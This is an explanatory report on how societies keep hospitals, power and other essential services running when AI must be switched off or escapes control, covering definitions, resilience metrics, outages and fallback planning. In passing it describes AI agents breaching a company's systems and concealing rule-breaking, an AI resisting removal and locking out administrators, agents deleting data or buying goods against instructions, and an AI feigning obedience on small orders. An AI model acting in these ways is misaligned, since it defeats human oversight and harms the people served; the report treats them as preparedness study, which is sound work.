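# Societal resilience to loss of control over AI: keeping essential functions running, recovering, and where recovery stops working

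## What loss of control and resilience mean

Societal resilience to loss of control over AI is a society's ability to keep food supplies, medical care, electricity and government running when AI systems fail, have to be switched off, or act outside human control, and to restore normal service afterwards. The subject combines disaster planning, which has long dealt with blackouts and storms, and AI safety, where most work is about preventing loss of control. Work on how to respond once a loss of control has begun is recent, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, dates most of the directly relevant literature to the preceding year.

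An imaginary hospital uses AI to sort arriving patients by urgency, read scans, check prescriptions and draw up the staff rota. At nine in the morning it is ordered to switch all of it off by ten, because the same model has begun to act on its own elsewhere. At five past ten, the hospital still needs ventilators and the electricity to run them, oxygen, blood, the drug store, and some record of which patient has had which drug. Most scans can wait until the afternoon, but a patient with a suspected stroke needs one immediately. Billing can wait for weeks, but not so long that suppliers stop delivering.

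The list soon includes things outside the building, such as the trains nurses take to work and the water supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives an example from New York. After Hurricane Sandy struck the city in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

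An essential function is a service whose long interruption endangers life or government. The usual examples are food, water, power, health care and payments. The term refers to the service, however people deliver it. A hospital needs to sort its patients, for example, but either software or a nurse with a clipboard can do the sorting.

### Extremely costly, or impossible

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents, can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays.

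The survey's 2026 definition covers both cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the costly cases counted. Gruetzemacher bases his whole planning scheme on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly, people can plan how to stop the system, make sure it cannot start again, and repair the damage, including any caused by stopping it. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, so all the useful work has to happen before the event, with the aim of making it possible to regain control, even if doing so would be extremely costly. One of his examples is a shutdown mechanism for power stations that people operate physically and that no cyberattack can bypass.

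Whether a loss of control is "impossible" to recover from therefore depends on the society as well as the AI system. The same system might be unstoppable where every power station can be controlled only through software, but ruinous and still stoppable where engineers can operate the stations by hand. Sorting cases in advance is difficult. Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that must hold for control to stay recoverable, but he concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage the job. Such a list seems very hard to complete, because the AI may be cleverer than the experts and find ways to defeat people that they missed. He also notes that impossible cases need not end in extinction, since people might survive but be permanently disempowered.

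How likely any of this is remains disputed. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require, all at once, an AI system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, in part because AI agents still lost track of long tasks. That summer, however, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together outside the laboratory.

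Whether the breach was itself a loss of control depends on the definition. Under the Panel's broad definition, loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Agents that break into another company's systems plausibly meet it. But people did stop the incident, and nothing in the Panel's account suggests that doing so was "extremely costly", so the breach resembled loss of control but did not meet the narrower definition. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

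### Three degrees

Disagreement over the term has practical consequences. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses yet another definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. The study found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A hospital director who gets the nine o'clock order could reasonably wonder who had the authority to send it, and on what grounds.

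Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed three degrees of loss of control. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and drew the three degrees from the chart.

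Deviation is harm that people can stop easily. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest. Bounded loss of control is great damage that people can contain, though doing so may take great effort and cause further losses. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict.

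Most of the concrete thinking has therefore gone into the middle degree, where resilience also has the most to offer because recovery is still possible. The boundaries between the degrees deserve less trust than the categories. Stix and colleagues took the line between deviation and bounded loss of control from a 2011 American government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if losses exceeded $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The least expensive scenario on their chart costs $30 billion, more than twenty times that threshold, so the scenarios do little to show where the line should be.

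They also used one cost estimate for both axes, reasoning that longer-lasting harms cost more. That may be true on average, but using one estimate means the chart cannot distinguish a short catastrophe from a long, moderate disruption. This difference is what matters most for a hospital, because staff who can improvise for a day may not manage for a month. The method also left out human disempowerment because its cost was too uncertain to estimate. A future in which everyone survives but nobody can control what happens therefore does not appear on the chart, although its permanence would put it close to the strict end.

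### Control over what?

All these definitions concern whether people can direct or stop an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Things that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, don't count as goals. Under this definition, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook lacks control over what he farms for, because he will still go hungry.

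Since goals come in levels, control can fail at one level and hold at another. The *Titanic* is an example. The ship could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew could not save it. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have achieved the higher goal of reaching New York alive, though later than planned.

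Applied to the hospital, this separates control of the AI from control of the care, which the other definitions tend to combine. The staff might keep full control of the AI, switching off every system by ten o'clock as ordered, and still lose patients because nobody remembers how to run the ward without it. Or a model might run outside anyone's control on servers abroad for weeks while the wards carry on with paper charts. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

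They list four things that anyone in control must have, which can serve as a rough checklist. Staff must be able to set goals and change them, for example by cancelling routine surgery. Staff also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so somebody has to be able to see which patient is getting worse. They need enough capacity to handle whatever happens that day. The list's term for this is requisite variety, which comes from cybernetics. A hospital that cut its night shift when it bought the software may lack this capacity. Finally, the departments must not work against one another.

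This definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a small loss of control, and Chin and colleagues readily say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. No government could base an emergency power on it. The narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a better trigger for action, though Chin and colleagues' definition is a better guide to what needs protecting. Keeping hospital wards running on paper records is also less reassuring if the AI system that is out of control is working to take over the wards too.

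### Accident and adversary

Gruetzemacher divides recoverable cases into adversarial and accidental loss of control. In adversarial cases, an AI system acts to defeat human attempts to stop it. In accidental cases, no AI works against people, and the causes are dependence, speed or interaction. For example, people forget how to manage without their AI systems, or many agents affect one another faster than any human can follow.

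Real events so far include small examples of each. In December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt an entire environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues describe the deletion as inadvertent, which makes it an accident, but it was far too small and reversible to count as loss of control in the narrow sense. The Hugging Face breach can be classed, cautiously, as adversarial. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two readings of it. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern is that current training methods may leave agents with aims nobody gave them, and with a readiness to break safety rules they understand and hide having done so. That concealment would make an agent an adversary.

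For operators of essential services, the distinction between an accident and an adversary matters mainly because it determines how long an outage lasts. Against an accident, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock exchange in a crash. They stop the runaway interaction, and engineers then find the cause and restore the systems, at first in a restricted safe mode. Against an adversary, each measure has to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because a system that has hidden copies of itself could resume when the power returns. The same order at nine o'clock could therefore disrupt the hospital for a day or leave it without AI indefinitely, and nobody may know which when the order is given. Gruetzemacher grants that interacting systems can produce behaviour that looks hostile but isn't, and he leaves the question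 of how to tell the two apart to later work.

The literature does not agree on whether accidents count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and discuss the slow loss that comes from over-reliance partly under human autonomy. Gruetzemacher adopts their definition but includes over-reliance in it. The wording allows this, and it is also sensible, because it makes little difference to a patient whether the ward stopped working because an AI system resisted control or because everyone had forgotten how to work without it.

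### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Three kinds of effort address loss of control over AI. Prevention makes it less likely to begin, for instance through better training methods or tighter limits on what an AI system may access. Containment stops a system from operating or spreading, for instance by shutting off computers, networks or power. Resilience is the capacity to keep essential functions running through a disruption, restore them and adapt afterwards.

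Containment and resilience depend on each other because the same electricity supplies data centres and hospital ventilators. Gruetzemacher grades containment in classes that run from isolating a single site to shutting down critical infrastructure, and he argues that leaders will order the drastic measures only if they expect society to survive them. On that view, a hospital that can run without AI, or without the network, protects its patients and also makes leaders more likely to order a shutdown.

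Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions: resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting. Engineers often trace these on a performance curve, a graph of how much of a service people receive over time. Measures to resist a shock reduce its likelihood or severity before it comes. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, in case someone has used AI to design a pathogen. Measures to absorb a shock keep critical functions going while it lasts, as when a utility under AI-assisted cyberattack isolates the infected part of its network and runs on backup equipment. The utility recovers by restoring its computers from offline backups, and adapts by reporting the incident to a body that can use the lesson to make the next attack less damaging.

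The functions overlap, as the paper notes, and resistance also overlaps with prevention. The paper's examples of resistance include independent audits of AI systems before deployment, which are also a form of prevention. This overlap does little harm as long as nobody counts the same audit twice, both as a reason to think failure is unlikely and as a reason to think it is survivable.

Their table of example measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, but none for loss of control. The closest is the last, cross-cutting row, which lists designs that keep a human in the loop so that critical functions continue when AI systems fail, and incident response protocols to restore those functions. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work in an AI context, and the examples in the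 table come from risks that predate AI.

The row on cyberattacks is a poor model for the missing row. A hospital recovering from ransomware can usually trust its own tools. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to help detect attacks and manage emergencies, but in a loss of control, someone may have just ordered those AI tools shut off. A human in the loop helps only if that person can still do the work. Offline copies help when the fault lies in the computers, but they can't restore a skill that no one on the staff has practised in years. A society will still be able to recover from some kinds of failure under those conditions but not others, and the question is which kinds are recoverable.

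## How resilience is described and measured

Engineers comparing how well two towns came through a storm usually start from a performance curve, Q(t), which shows the level of service at time t. A value of 100 is the normal level and 0 is no service. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced the method in a 2003 study of how communities withstand earthquakes, and most research on infrastructure still builds on it.

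The lowest point of the curve gives the depth of the loss, and so a rough idea of how well the service absorbed the shock. The slope on the way back up gives the speed of repair. The level at which the curve flattens out shows how far the service has recovered, which may be less than fully. Bruneau and colleagues combined depth and duration in one number, the area between the curve and the normal level:

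R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here t₀ is when the disruption begins and t₁ is when service returns to normal. R measures lost resilience, so lower values are better.

Suppose Service A falls to 20% of normal and then recovers steadily over five days. Its loss is a triangle 80 points high and five days long, so R is ½ × 80 × 5, or 200 percentage-point-days. Service B falls only to 80%, stays there for ten days and then recovers at once. Its loss is a rectangle of 20 × 10, so R is also 200. The two disruptions are equally bad by this measure.

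Now suppose people die when the service is below 50%, as they might if it supplied oxygen to hospital wards. Service A recovers from 20% at 16 percentage points a day, so it spends about 1.9 days below 50%, while Service B never falls that low. Counting only the shortfall below 50% gives about 28 percentage-point-days for A and zero for B.

The plain area is the right measure for anything people can store. A loss of 200 percentage-point-days equals two full days of normal supply, so a hospital with two days' oxygen in its own tanks could get through either disruption. The area doesn't suit cases where harm depends on how deep the loss is, or only on how long it lasts. For example, nurses who cover the gap by working double shifts may manage A's five days but not B's ten.

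A level of 80% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every household has a fifth less water than usual or that one household in five has none. Electricity curves usually describe the second case, because they count the customers who are cut off. If B is an electricity supply and the same fifth of its customers have no power for ten days, B could be the deadlier of the two.

### Curves from real blackouts

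Most published curves come from simulations. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Li and Mostafavi, 2023) instead uses 222 curves built from records of power cuts in Hurricane Irma (2017), Hurricane Ida (2021) and an ice storm in Austin, Texas (2023). Each curve covers one county or ZIP code. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape. Some were triangles, like A, and others were trapezoids, in which service stayed at its lowest level for days before rising. Both shapes appeared in the same hurricane.

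In four of the five triangular groups, recovery was fast until about 80 to 90% of service had returned, then slowed sharply. In one group of Florida counties, power first returned at more than ten percentage points a day, then at roughly one. Projecting the early pace forward would therefore give the last customers a restoration date that is much too early. Li and Mostafavi infer that grids restore critical functions first, but they had no data on how the utilities planned their repairs. The same slowdown would appear if crews began with the lines that serve the most people. The groups also overlap considerably, so the shapes are tendencies at best.

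### Four meanings of one word

A curve that dips and comes back suits the idea of resilience as a return to equilibrium better than it suits other ideas of resilience. Hollnagel recounts in *Resilience Engineering* that engineers first used the word to explain why some kinds of wood can take a sudden heavy load without breaking. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used it for an ecosystem's ability to absorb changes and still exist. He contrasted this with stability, the ability to return to equilibrium, which is closer to what many engineers now mean by resilience.

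David Woods, an engineer who studies how people keep complex systems running, sorted modern uses of the term "resilience" into four concepts in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). The first is rebound, a return to normal after a shock. The second is robustness, the ability to withstand the shock. The third is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise goes beyond what the system can normally handle. The fourth is sustained adaptability, which means the system is organised so that it can keep adapting as conditions change.

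Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, applies the scheme to a power grid. Repair crews help the grid rebound, and composite poles that survive a storm make it robust. Backup generators extend it during a blackout, while microgrids, small local networks that can run on their own, help it adapt to new needs. Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another, since a composite pole is stronger than a wooden one but costs more and is harder to replace. The generator is a doubtful example of extensibility, because operators buy it for a blackout they have foreseen. A better example of Woods's idea is a hospital's night staff working out how to keep patients breathing by hand after the generator fails too.

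Erik Hollnagel, who helped found resilience engineering, defines resilience by what a system can do. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2009), he calls a system resilient if it can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. The four abilities he lists are responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. A hospital that has just lost its AI responds by sorting patients on paper, and monitors its wards to see which one is falling behind. Afterwards it should learn from what went wrong and anticipate what it might lose in the next shutdown. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, gives a slightly different list that includes synchronising, which means keeping people in different roles coordinated as events speed up.

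A performance curve mainly captures how well an organisation responds. A hospital can stop anticipating trouble for years without any dip in its service.

### Robust and brittle at once

The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a sudden collapse when events push a system past its limits. A very robust system can still be brittle. Woods quotes the researchers Jean Carlson and John Doyle on systems that are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". Similarly, according to *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems* (2018), tropical ecosystems may cope better than temperate ones with normal stresses but worse with new ones.

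This happens partly because designers have limited resources and spend them on the shocks they can list. A hospital that has had two power cuts in ten years and no other serious failure might buy a second generator and pay for it by abolishing its paper records. It would then be safer in a power cut but in more danger if it were ordered to switch off its software. The generator would not help, and nobody could find out which patient had been given which drug.

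Woods argues that success makes this worse. When a system works well, its owners use it to do more, run it faster and connect it more tightly to other systems. Average performance improves, but a larger share of the remaining failures are big. Staff catch small problems by improvising, often out of their managers' sight, so the managers conclude that the plan works. When something goes wrong, the managers blame people for departing from the plan and enforce it more strictly, which discourages the improvising that had kept the system going. Woods draws mostly on case studies from emergency medicine, space mission control and internet companies, which make the mechanism believable but give little idea of how common it is.

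Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up its ability to respond. Suppose the nurses with clipboards can sort twelve patients an hour and eleven are arriving. The queue is short and the performance curve is at 100, but one bus crash would overwhelm them. The useful measure compares their spare capacity with the demand they may face in the next few hours.

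An organisation can also break down without running out of capacity. Its departments may work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own targets while making the others' work harder. Or it may keep to an approach that no longer fits its circumstances. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost after managers under pressure to keep to schedule discounted evidence that it was operating well outside its limits.

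### Judging a capacity by one event

A system's response to one past shock is weak evidence of its resilience if resilience includes coping with surprises. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) criticize their own field for relying on such evidence in *Do we practice what we preach*. They examined 302 published definitions of resilience in engineering and found that the large majority describe a capacity, which a system has whether or not anything is going wrong. Many studies then measure this capacity with a single performance curve. Bruneau and colleagues, for example, defined resilience as an ability to deal with hazards and disasters in general but scored it from the outcome of one.

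The curve depends on the shock as well as the system, so a weak grid will score well after a mild storm. Some of the system's capacity may also go unused in a given event. If a dike holds, nobody needs the pumps behind it, so they don't affect the curve for that flood, although they would matter greatly in a worse one.

Capacity can fall while performance stays the same. Halekotte and colleagues describe a storm that destroys only a spare power line. No customer notices, but the grid is less able to absorb the next storm, and operators who watch only the performance curve may miss the danger. A hospital loses capacity in the same way when the last nurse who knows how to run the ward using paper records retires.

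Defenders of the single curve have a fair case because the data exist, the result is easy to interpret, and a close study of one failure can lead directly to repairs. Halekotte and colleagues accept these advantages but object to treating the score for one event as a score for the capacity. Researchers who define resilience as an outcome avoid this mismatch, though their scores apply only to the event they studied.

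One remedy is to draw many curves, for shocks of different kinds and sizes. This shows where a system fails, but analysts must still choose the shocks, so they leave out the ones nobody thought of. Another is to measure properties that exist before any disruption, such as spare lines, stocks and trained staff. These indicators can be measured at any time, but studies often add them up with arbitrary weights. A hospital with no fuel can then raise its score by buying more generators, even though it can't run them. Few studies check whether the indicators predict how systems perform in a disruption.

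Halekotte and colleagues therefore want to combine the two. Analysts would routinely monitor properties and use real or simulated crises to find out which ones matter. Where no good simulation exists, they could take experts through imagined crises and ask what would help. Planners have no past curve to study for a severe loss of control over AI, so they have little besides indicators and imagined crises.

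### Scoring a country for AI risk

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies the indicator approach to advanced AI. It is meant to help governments plan their defences and AI developers decide what safeguards a model needs in a particular country. It groups indicators into vulnerability, or background conditions that expose a society to harm; coping capacity, or the means to respond and recover in the immediate aftermath; and adaptive capacity, or policies that reduce the risk over the longer term.

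The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, possible indicators include a country's reliance on digital services (vulnerability), how quickly organisations install security patches (coping) and the supply of future specialists (adaptive). Some proxies are loose. For example, the number of GitHub (a code-sharing website) users in a country can stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

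A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, found specific gaps, for example in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Gandhi and colleagues did not attempt an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can rank first while being badly prepared if other countries are worse. The framework also describes a single moment and shows little about how its parts would work together in a crisis.

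Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to deal with it were still underdeveloped. The existing indicators don't measure this capacity well. AI systems that predict cyberattacks and monitor for disease outbreaks count as signs of adaptive capacity. That makes sense when the attackers are human, but a country could raise its score by depending more on systems it may have to switch off. Economic development also counts in a country's favour, though a rich country may have automated more of its hospitals and power stations. Better indicators for loss of control would be how long a waterworks can run with its AI off and how many of its staff have practised running it that way in the past year.

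### Two losses the curve misses

Bruneau's integral ends at t₁, when service returns to normal, so it has no end point if service never does. If Service C falls to 90% and stays there permanently, it loses 200 percentage-point-days after 20 days, as much as A or B, and ten times that after 200 days. The total grows without limit, as it would for a service that fell to 20% and stayed there, so the full integral cannot distinguish a minor permanent loss from a catastrophic one.

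Analysts avoid this problem by choosing a date to stop counting, but the score then depends on the date. In one group of Louisiana ZIP codes, Li and Mostafavi saw almost no recovery before their data ended, two weeks after Hurricane Ida struck. An area calculated from those curves would include only the loss up to that day. The formula also counts deliberate change as damage. If a hospital chose never to bring back its AI and settled at 95% of its old patient numbers, its calculated loss would keep growing forever, even if everyone preferred the new arrangement.

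The other kind of loss does not show on the curve. A town's AI-run water network could keep delivering clean water to every tap after it stops taking instructions from its engineers. They could not send extra water to a district where there is a fire, or shut the network down. Q(t) would still be 100 and the integral would be zero. Yet if control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, as Chin and colleagues define it, the town would have lost control of its water. On the scale of a whole society, this is close to what writers on gradual disempowerment fear.

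The engineers could test for it by occasionally giving the network a harmless order, such as lowering the pressure in one street, and recording how long it takes to comply. They could plot those times as a second curve beside the first. The test would work fairly well for faults and forgotten passwords, but much less well against an AI system that obeyed small orders to hide that it would refuse a large one.

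## Running essential services without AI

A hospital that has to switch off its AI within the hour can only fall back on what it has already set up. Organisations have long done this kind of preparation, called continuity planning, for fires, floods and power cuts. Planners list the essential functions, trace what each one depends on and decide how long an interruption people can tolerate. They then build a fallback mode, a simpler way of delivering the service by hand or with other technology, and rehearse it. AI makes dependencies harder to trace, because much of the AI behind a service belongs to suppliers. It also tends to weaken the fallback, because staff get out of practice while the AI does their work.

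### Setting the longest tolerable interruption

Financial regulators have written these steps into binding rules. In *Operational resilience*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to identify their important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or markets, and to set an impact tolerance for each one. The tolerance is the most disruption the firm can allow before that harm occurs. The rules came into force in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to map what each service relies on, test it, and pay for whatever was needed to stay within their tolerances.

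An impact tolerance is in effect a limit on the performance curve. A hospital might decide it can go ten minutes without a way of sorting emergency patients, four hours without checked prescriptions, three days without a new staff rota and a month without billing (the figures are illustrative). The limit is set by the harm the disruption would do, so the hospital has to restore prescription checks within four hours whether the AI failed, the supplier went bankrupt or the government ordered a shutdown. This suits loss of control well, since its cause is hard to predict.

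The rules leave firms some discretion about what to prepare for. JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms* explains that a firm must be able to stay within its tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption, and that regulators expect any firm that fails to tell them. A firm that thinks losing all its AI at once is implausible could leave that case out of its tests. Each firm also sets tolerances for its own services. Someone whose bank is down for two days can often pay with another bank's card, but not if the same fault has stopped both banks.

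The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, puts more emphasis on suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for computing services and test their continuity plans at least once a year. Before signing a contract for a critical function, they must consider whether they could easily replace the supplier. They also need a plan for leaving that supplier. European supervisors oversee the suppliers that the financial sector depends on most, and in November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

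An exit plan usually assumes that the firm has an alternative to switch to, so it works when one supplier fails or raises its prices but is much less useful when every supplier of the same technology has to stop. Neither set of rules explicitly requires a firm to show that it could run without AI, although a supervisor could ask for that under either.

### Tracing dependence through suppliers

Hospital managers probably know that AI reads their scans, but they may not know that their drug wholesaler uses it to decide how much insulin to send, or that the company behind their patient records relies on a coding agent to repair its software. When the chatbots Claude and Grok both failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, the programming tool Cursor also went down because it ran on them. A company that used only Cursor lost the service even though it had no contract with the supplier of either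 chatbot.

Published figures show that AI use is widespread, but they don't measure how much would stop without it. When the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75% were using AI. According to the US government's health technology office, 71% of American general hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient record systems that year, and most of them got at least some of it from the company that supplied the system. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI. Almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

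These surveys count a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings the same as one that uses it to approve payments. Continuity planners need to know what share of essential functions would fall below their tolerance if the AI stopped, but public data on this are scarce.

Supplier concentration is somewhat easier to measure. In the British survey, the three most common cloud providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most common AI model providers made up 44%. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. These shares probably understate how much firms rely on the same suppliers, because an AI company may itself rent computers from a cloud company or a direct competitor.

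### When shared technology failed

The failures of 3 September 2026 show how quickly the alternatives to a failed AI service can run out. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incident with Claude lasted from 9:26 to 12:16 Eastern time. Grok failed at 9:30 and recovered shortly after 1:00, and OpenAI's incident with ChatGPT lasted from 10:43 to 12:55. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) calculates that the three incidents overlapped for 93 minutes. This is an upper estimate of how long users had none of the three services, because OpenAI fixed its first fault after 34 minutes. Its status page showed a second period of errors later, according to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026).

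Nobody has established a common cause for all three outages, but there is a plausible one for Grok's and Claude's. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (ITPro, *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). A customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude may therefore have been relying on the same site for both. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's outage. Some people suspected that users leaving the other two services had overloaded ChatGPT, but that remains a guess.

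Smaller failures have become common. The network-testing company Ookla counts days on which users report more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. It found six such days across four major AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the rise mostly reflects one fast-growing supplier. Most AI outages are short. One on 23 November 2026 affected all of Claude's main models and lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to the monitoring site IsAIDownNow, in *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*. Customers can wait out an outage of that length, so they learn little from it about whether they could manage for a week.

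Cloud failures have lasted longer. In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases spread through its cloud services in a single region and took more than 14 hours to clear. It disrupted services including ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack. Tauschek also describes a 2017 Amazon failure, which began when an operator mistyped a command and removed too many storage servers. Netflix stayed up because its engineers had built it to survive the loss of components. Amazon could not update its public status page because the tool for editing it depended on the broken storage.

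Recovering from the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 took far more manual work. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to restart many of them one at a time. Noam reports in *Into the next generation of digital protection* that Delta Air Lines fared worse than its competitors. Its schedule was disrupted for five days, and it cancelled more than 5,000 flights and had to reset over 40,000 servers by hand, at a cost of about $500 million. In England, the update also took down a records system that many family doctors used. Paper records and handwritten prescriptions got most of them through the Friday of the failure, and they then had a weekend to catch up.

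Ukraine's power companies had a better fallback when they were deliberately attacked. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three regional distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the substations. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Two months later, the companies were still operating without much of their automation.

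The Ukrainian crews could bypass the computers, while Delta had to repair its own before it could fly normally. That difference probably mattered more than the number of machines affected. But the comparison makes manual operation look a little better than it is. The attack hit three distributors, and the high-voltage grid that supplied them kept working, so the substations still had power. The crews also had working vehicles, breakers with manual controls, and enough people who knew where everything was. A company that had replaced its local crews with remote control could not have done the same, even with identical breakers.

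### Why a second AI supplier is a weak backup

Buying from two AI suppliers seems cheaper than keeping manual skills alive, and it often makes sense for everyday outages, but its value depends on how independently the two suppliers fail. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, an illustrative figure. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both suppliers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both are then down for about nine and a half hours a year, roughly ten times as long. Even a small share of common-cause failures therefore greatly reduces the protection a second supplier provides.

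On the same assumptions, three independent suppliers would all be down at the same time for about half a minute a year. The September outage lasted 93 minutes. One morning isn't enough to establish whether suppliers fail independently, since people noticed it because it was unusual, but it gives planners good reason not to assume that they do.

Two AI suppliers can fail together if they share a cloud, a data centre or a company that routes their traffic. In June 2025 Google distributed a faulty policy update across its cloud within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Some services at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, also failed because one of its storage systems relied on Google's cloud. Tauschek points out that a failure can also spread through customers. When one AI supplier goes down, its users' software automatically sends their requests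 to another, which may then fail under the extra load.

Switching can also fail because staff lack accounts with the second supplier, or because the backup model needs different instructions to do the same task. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a piece of work to see whether employees can finish it without asking engineers for help.

A loss of control raises a harder problem than a model that stops working, because the backup might run perfectly and still be unsafe to use. If the hospital had to withdraw its first model because training had given it unintended aims, a second model trained by similar methods would be suspect too. The hospital could keep using the second model only if someone could show fairly quickly that it lacked the flaw. Both models could also make the same mistake in checking prescriptions. Switching would then appear to restore the service, but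 patients would still receive the wrong doses.

A useful backup has to be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the main system. For example, a hospital that uses an AI model to check prescriptions could keep an older program that compares each prescription with a fixed list of dangerous drug combinations. The program is much less capable than the model, but it is unlikely to share the model's flaws, and the hospital can run it on its own computers. Pharmacists differ from the model even more, and they can also serve as a backup if the hospital has enough of them.

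### How fallbacks disappear

When AI works well in a service, the service usually ends up with fewer people who could do the work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is normal, or with AI support. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0.

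A screening service would have good reason to adopt such a system. The trial did not cut staff, but a service that reduced its reading hours in line with the workload would keep only 56% of them. If it then lost the AI, it could have two radiologists read just over half of the mammograms, or one radiologist read all of them, with a second reading for about one in eight. The second option keeps every woman's appointment but gives up most of the double-checking. The service should choose in advance, because women may otherwise wait weeks while managers decide.

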